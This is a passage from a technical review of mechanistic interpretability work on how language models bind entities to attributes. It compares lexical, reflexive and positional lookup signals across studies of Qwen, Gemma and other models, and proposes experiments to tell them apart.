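The ratio also leaves out reflexive and mixed answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are lexical and 20% are positional, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If a quarter of the positional answers become mixed, the ratio rises to 2, even though the lexical share is still 30%. Leaving out the reflexive lookup makes sense for the small models, because their test questions always name the colour, which comes before the shape. It's harder to justify for a general claim about how the Qwen models bind entities. The ratio in *Shifting Mechanisms* avoids this problem by counting lexical and reflexive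 answers together. Reporting all the shares would be better still, because a single ratio doesn't show how each share changed.

Probes give some independent support. In all three generations, a shape's colour was easier to read from the shape's token in the vision version than in the text version. It also became readable in the order expected from the colour-matching circuit. But probing doesn't show whether the model uses that information, and Buzeta and colleagues considered knockouts too computationally demanding for models of this size.

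Even if the Qwen 3 gap is real, the images may not have caused it. The vision versions had additional training, which could differ from the text versions' training in its text, document length and instruction tuning. Both models in each pair from the two older generations are labelled "Instruct", but the Qwen 3 pair is Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, so the pair with the largest gap may also be the least closely matched.

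The text models are another reason for doubt, because the ratio rose by 0.601 from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, almost as much as the 0.644 difference between Qwen 3 and its vision version. Something other than adding a vision encoder can evidently shift the mixture by nearly that much. Separating the effect of images would require further training of two copies of one text model, one on pictures and the other on written descriptions of the same pictures, and patching every layer before and after.

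## Do other accounts of binding support a split into three signals?

Studies that describe binding in other terms mostly don't contradict the three-signal account, but they use the same words for different things. The most confusing word is "symbolic", which Buzeta and colleagues use for lookup by name, while two of the studies below use it for lookups that Gur-Arieh and colleagues would call positional.

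### What makes an attention head positional?

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, classify attention heads by what stays the same when tokens trade places. Let $s_{kj}$ be the score, before the softmax, that the final token would give to the vector of token $k$ if that vector stood at place $j$. In an ordinary run every vector is at its own place, so the scores are $s_{11}$, $s_{22}$ and so on. On a given input, a head is positional if only the place matters and symbolic if only the vector matters:

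$$\text{positional: } s_{kj} = s_{jj} \qquad\qquad \text{symbolic: } s_{kj} = s_{kk} \qquad \text{for all } j, k$$

A head can't be both unless it spreads its attention evenly. To get from the score of token $j$ to that of token $k$, first put $k$'s vector at place $j$, then move it to its own place. The first step changes nothing in a positional head, and the second changes nothing in a symbolic one. If a head is nearly both, all its scores must be nearly equal. Urrutia and colleagues prove this as a bound on the variance of the scores, with $j$ and $k$ drawn at random from the tokens before the final one:

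$$\text{Var}(s_{jj}) \leq \mathbb{E}\big[(s_{kj}-s_{jj})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s_{kj}-s_{kk})^2\big]$$

This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that one head can match by both order and name, because both kinds of match count as symbolic here. An order ID is part of the token's vector, so if the vector at "tea" moves to another position, its "fourth" label moves too, and a head that matches on "fourth" will attend to the new position. All three lookups are therefore symbolic by this definition.

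Urrutia and colleagues' scores for real models lead to the same classification. They gave gemma-2-2b-it 256 sentences like "Alice likes the color Red", asked about one person, and swapped sentences in the list. Suppose a head gives Alice's sentence 80% of its attention and Bob's 10%. The positional score is 1 if those shares stay at the same places after the swap, and the symbolic score is 1 if they follow Alice and Bob. In either case, the other score is about 0.25 rather than zero because it is a cosine similarity. An order-ID lookup would score as symbolic, since the "Alice" in the question would pick up her new order ID and the head's attention would follow her.

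Heads in Gemma's early layers tended to be positional, and those in later layers tended to be symbolic. This fits retrieval after layer 18, but it doesn't show which lookup the model uses. Heads were also mostly symbolic for questions about the first sentence and became more positional for questions about later sentences. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that positional lookup is strong at the start of a list, because the two results measure different things.

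The closest agreement comes from tiny models. Urrutia and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to return the symbol at a given position in a list. It used rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that a head can respond to the distance between them. When the rotation was too slow, accuracy was lowest in the middle of the list. On a task that required matching symbols, accuracy was highest in the middle when the rotation was too fast.

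They also prove that the attention weight on the right place is U-shaped in an idealised head that scores place $i$ as $\cos(\theta(i-j))$ when the answer is at $j$. In an invented example with 20 places, $\theta = \pi/20$ and scores multiplied by 10, the right place gets 33% of the attention if it comes first, 25% if second, 22% if third and 20% in the middle. The evenly spaced addresses discussed earlier helped only the very first and last groups. When each address overlaps with several others, the second and third groups benefit too, which matches what Li and colleagues observed. But the curve is symmetric, so it predicts the same advantage just before the end of the list, where Li and colleagues didn't find one.

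### Is an abstract ID a fourth kind of signal?

Feng and Steinhardt's binding ID is a label that both members of a pair share, whatever the words are. The label could be the pair's number in the list, which would make it the positional signal. It could also be an arbitrary tag that distinguishes pairs without recording their order, which would make it a fourth kind of signal.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports that binding IDs emerge when the training data are diverse. The researchers trained networks from scratch on five-token sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next token is "tall". The tokens were arbitrary, and every sequence had a new pairing. To estimate the two IDs, they averaged the final-token vectors separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. They then subtracted one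 average and added the other, and counted how often the model switched to the other pair's attribute.

| Training | Share of answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Transformer, large vocabulary | 100% |
| Network without attention, large vocabulary | 100% |
| Transformer, only five different tokens | 23% |
| Transformer, every token always an entity or always an attribute | 44% |

The paper concludes that the diversity of the data matters and the architecture doesn't, but the ID it finds behaves like an order ID. The researchers swapped the two pairs, so that the first pair came second, and then copied the output of two first-layer heads from the original sequence into the swapped one. This pushed the model towards whichever attribute now came first. The heads' output therefore encodes a pair's place in the order rather than the pair itself. With sequences of fixed length, the ID could even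 be a token position.

The 44% also needn't mean the model binds less well. Restricting each token to one role doesn't reveal the answer, because the pairings are still new. A model that had learned to look up attributes by name would resist a swap that changes only the place information. The averages might also transfer poorly to tokens in unfamiliar roles, if the researchers tested with the roles reversed, as they did in their main task. A version of TargetRebind with at least four pairs could check for a lexical lookup.

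Averaging would also hide any tag that varied from prompt to prompt, just as it hid the names in Oh and Demberg's test. This study and Feng and Steinhardt's can therefore detect only the part of an ID that is predictable from position. In short lists, that part seems to be nearly the whole ID, since swapping the averages reversed almost every answer.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) describe a better candidate for a label that survives reordering. They used short texts that state several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. They propose that the model stores each city in a cell with two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, both assigned in order of introduction. If Jose is the second person introduced and "lives in" is the second relation, his current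 city is in cell (2, 2).

In the positional program, the model uses a number for the group, and the target place $k$ is given. In the cell account, the model stores $k$ as a second number, which extends the positional lookup to texts where one person has several attributes.

To find the cells, Dai and colleagues used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the directions in the activations that best predict the two numbers. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions at layer 15 were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. When they moved a city's vector within this space, the model's score for that city was highest in the city's own cell and fell smoothly with distance, much like the blurred positional signal. Disturbing the vectors along these directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

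These experiments can't show how much models rely on numbers compared with names. The researchers phrased the questions as analogies, roughly "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", to prevent the model from matching the wording of the text. They acknowledge that models may also use other mechanisms and that they didn't study how these interact.

They did test reordering, by changing the order of the facts for the second and third people but not the first. Directions learned from the reordered texts still predicted the original numbers well, and vice versa, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect). So the number for "lives in" seems to stay with that relation even when the relation moves within the sentence.

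But the model can recognise a moved relation only by its meaning, and relations with similar meanings also had similar representations in this space. If a relation usually appears at the same point in the training texts, the "number" may partly encode the relation's meaning. The test kept the people in order, so it gives little evidence about whether a person's number would stay the same if they were reordered.

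A prompt that introduces everyone before stating any facts could test that. The counterfactual could be "Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim are here. Pete loves pie, Ann loves ale, Tim loves tea, Joe loves jam. What does Joe love?" Joe is introduced second, but his clause comes fourth. The original uses different words: "Max, Eve, Sam and Lee are here. Eve loves cod, Max loves rum, Lee loves ham, Sam loves figs. What does Max love?" An experimenter would patch the final token just before retrieval.

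| What the patched ID records | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The place of the clause (fourth) | figs |
| The order of introduction (second) | cod |
| An arbitrary tag from the other prompt | No consistent item |
| Nothing relevant | rum |

The names and foods don't match, so lexical and reflexive lookups have nothing to match. An answer of "cod" would show that the ID belongs to a person and persists when the clauses come in a different order. The ID would still be a number, but a different one from the clause's position. The ten example prompts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues print, one for each task, can't distinguish a person's ID from the clause's position. In nine of them, each entity first appears in its own clause. The tenth names its two people beforehand ("John and Mary are working at a busy restaurant"), but their clauses follow in the same order. Strictly, a fourth kind of signal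 would have to be an ID that neither order nor wording predicts, and none of these studies has found one.

### More than one entity at a token

In all three lookups, an entity token holds information about its own group. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, find that it also holds information about the previous group. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits. They trained probes at the full stops to identify the traits of all the characters described so far. Each probe could select from several sets of directions, which they call slots.

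One slot held the current character's trait, and another held the previous character's. The two slots were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. Giving the probe a second slot raised its overall accuracy from 29.7% to 47.0%, and giving it four raised accuracy to 56.3%.

The model uses the second slot for some questions but not others. In a list like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens about Bob carry the information that Alice came before. Bogdan and Lindsey could change the answer to "Who came after Alice?" by patching those tokens. But when they asked for the name of the tall character, only patches at Alice's own tokens changed the answer, even though a probe could also read Alice's trait from the tokens about Bob.

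This agrees with the three-signal account on ordinary retrieval, which goes to the entity's own group. It also adds a label that the account lacks, the identity of the preceding entity. The model matches this label much as it would in a lexical lookup, but uses the match to answer a question about sequence.

Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that seem to require two bindings at one token: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Models then had to complete a statement about who prepares or consumes what. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on 400 prompts, and larger open models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1 often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

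The task exposes a gap in the lexical lookup as Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested it. The vectors at "food" and "drinks" can both carry the labels "Alice", "Bob", "prepares" and "consumes". If a head simply adds up the matches for "Bob" and "prepares", the two objects get the same score. To tell them apart, the model needs to represent which name goes with which verb. The three-entity tasks never require such a combined label, because either entity in the question identifies the group by itself.

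Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the successful models might store such combined labels, use matching slots for names and verbs, or spread the two bindings over neighbouring tokens. A model could also succeed without any of these. The second "prepares" comes right after "Bob", so that token can encode both Bob and which sentence it is in. The model could find that verb first and then fetch the object of the same sentence by position. The researchers tested only these models' answers, not their activations, so the results can't distinguish these explanations. Unfamiliar grammar may also explain some of the failures, because the sentences with a shared object are less common in English than either control version.

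### What is in the mixed outcomes?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain the mixed outcomes as errors caused by a blurred positional signal. Their case is strong because the answers cluster around the positional index, the probes confuse the same middle groups, and removing the match for a stronger signal leaves a similar spread of answers.

The fitted formula provides further support because it fits well without allowing any spread around the groups that the name and pointer indicate. With the model's measured positional scores in place of the bell curve, it came within a few hundredths of a perfect fit. If many mixed answers were near misses of the lexical or reflexive signal, it would have fitted worse. The close fit also counts against the idea that lookups by name often land on the next group because its tokens record the previous entity. Sorting the mixed answers by their distance from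 the lexical and reflexive indices would test this directly.

But the good fit can't rule out every unnamed signal, because the measured scores are averages of the model's scores for each positional index. Any other signal that depends on the group's place in the counterfactual would therefore count as positional. Such a signal could be a number for the order of introduction or the distance in tokens, though the filler experiments make distance unlikely to explain much. The blurred positional signal could be two sharper ones that sometimes disagree by a group or two.

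Averaging could also hide a signal that depends on the words themselves. For example, a pointer to "wine" might sometimes lead to "beer" because the words have similar meanings. This is conceivable because the cell study found similar representations for similar relations, though in a different kind of text. The entities change position between prompts, so these errors would be scattered over the list and mostly disappear in an average of 150 patches. They could explain a low rate of answers far from the positional index, but not the cluster around it. Researchers could test for them by checking whether wrong answers on individual prompts resemble the counterfactual answer in meaning more often than chance would predict.

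Positional blur is the simplest and best-supported explanation for the cluster itself. The more serious doubt is whether "positional" refers to a single signal. Prompts that separate the order of introduction from the order of the clauses would best test this.
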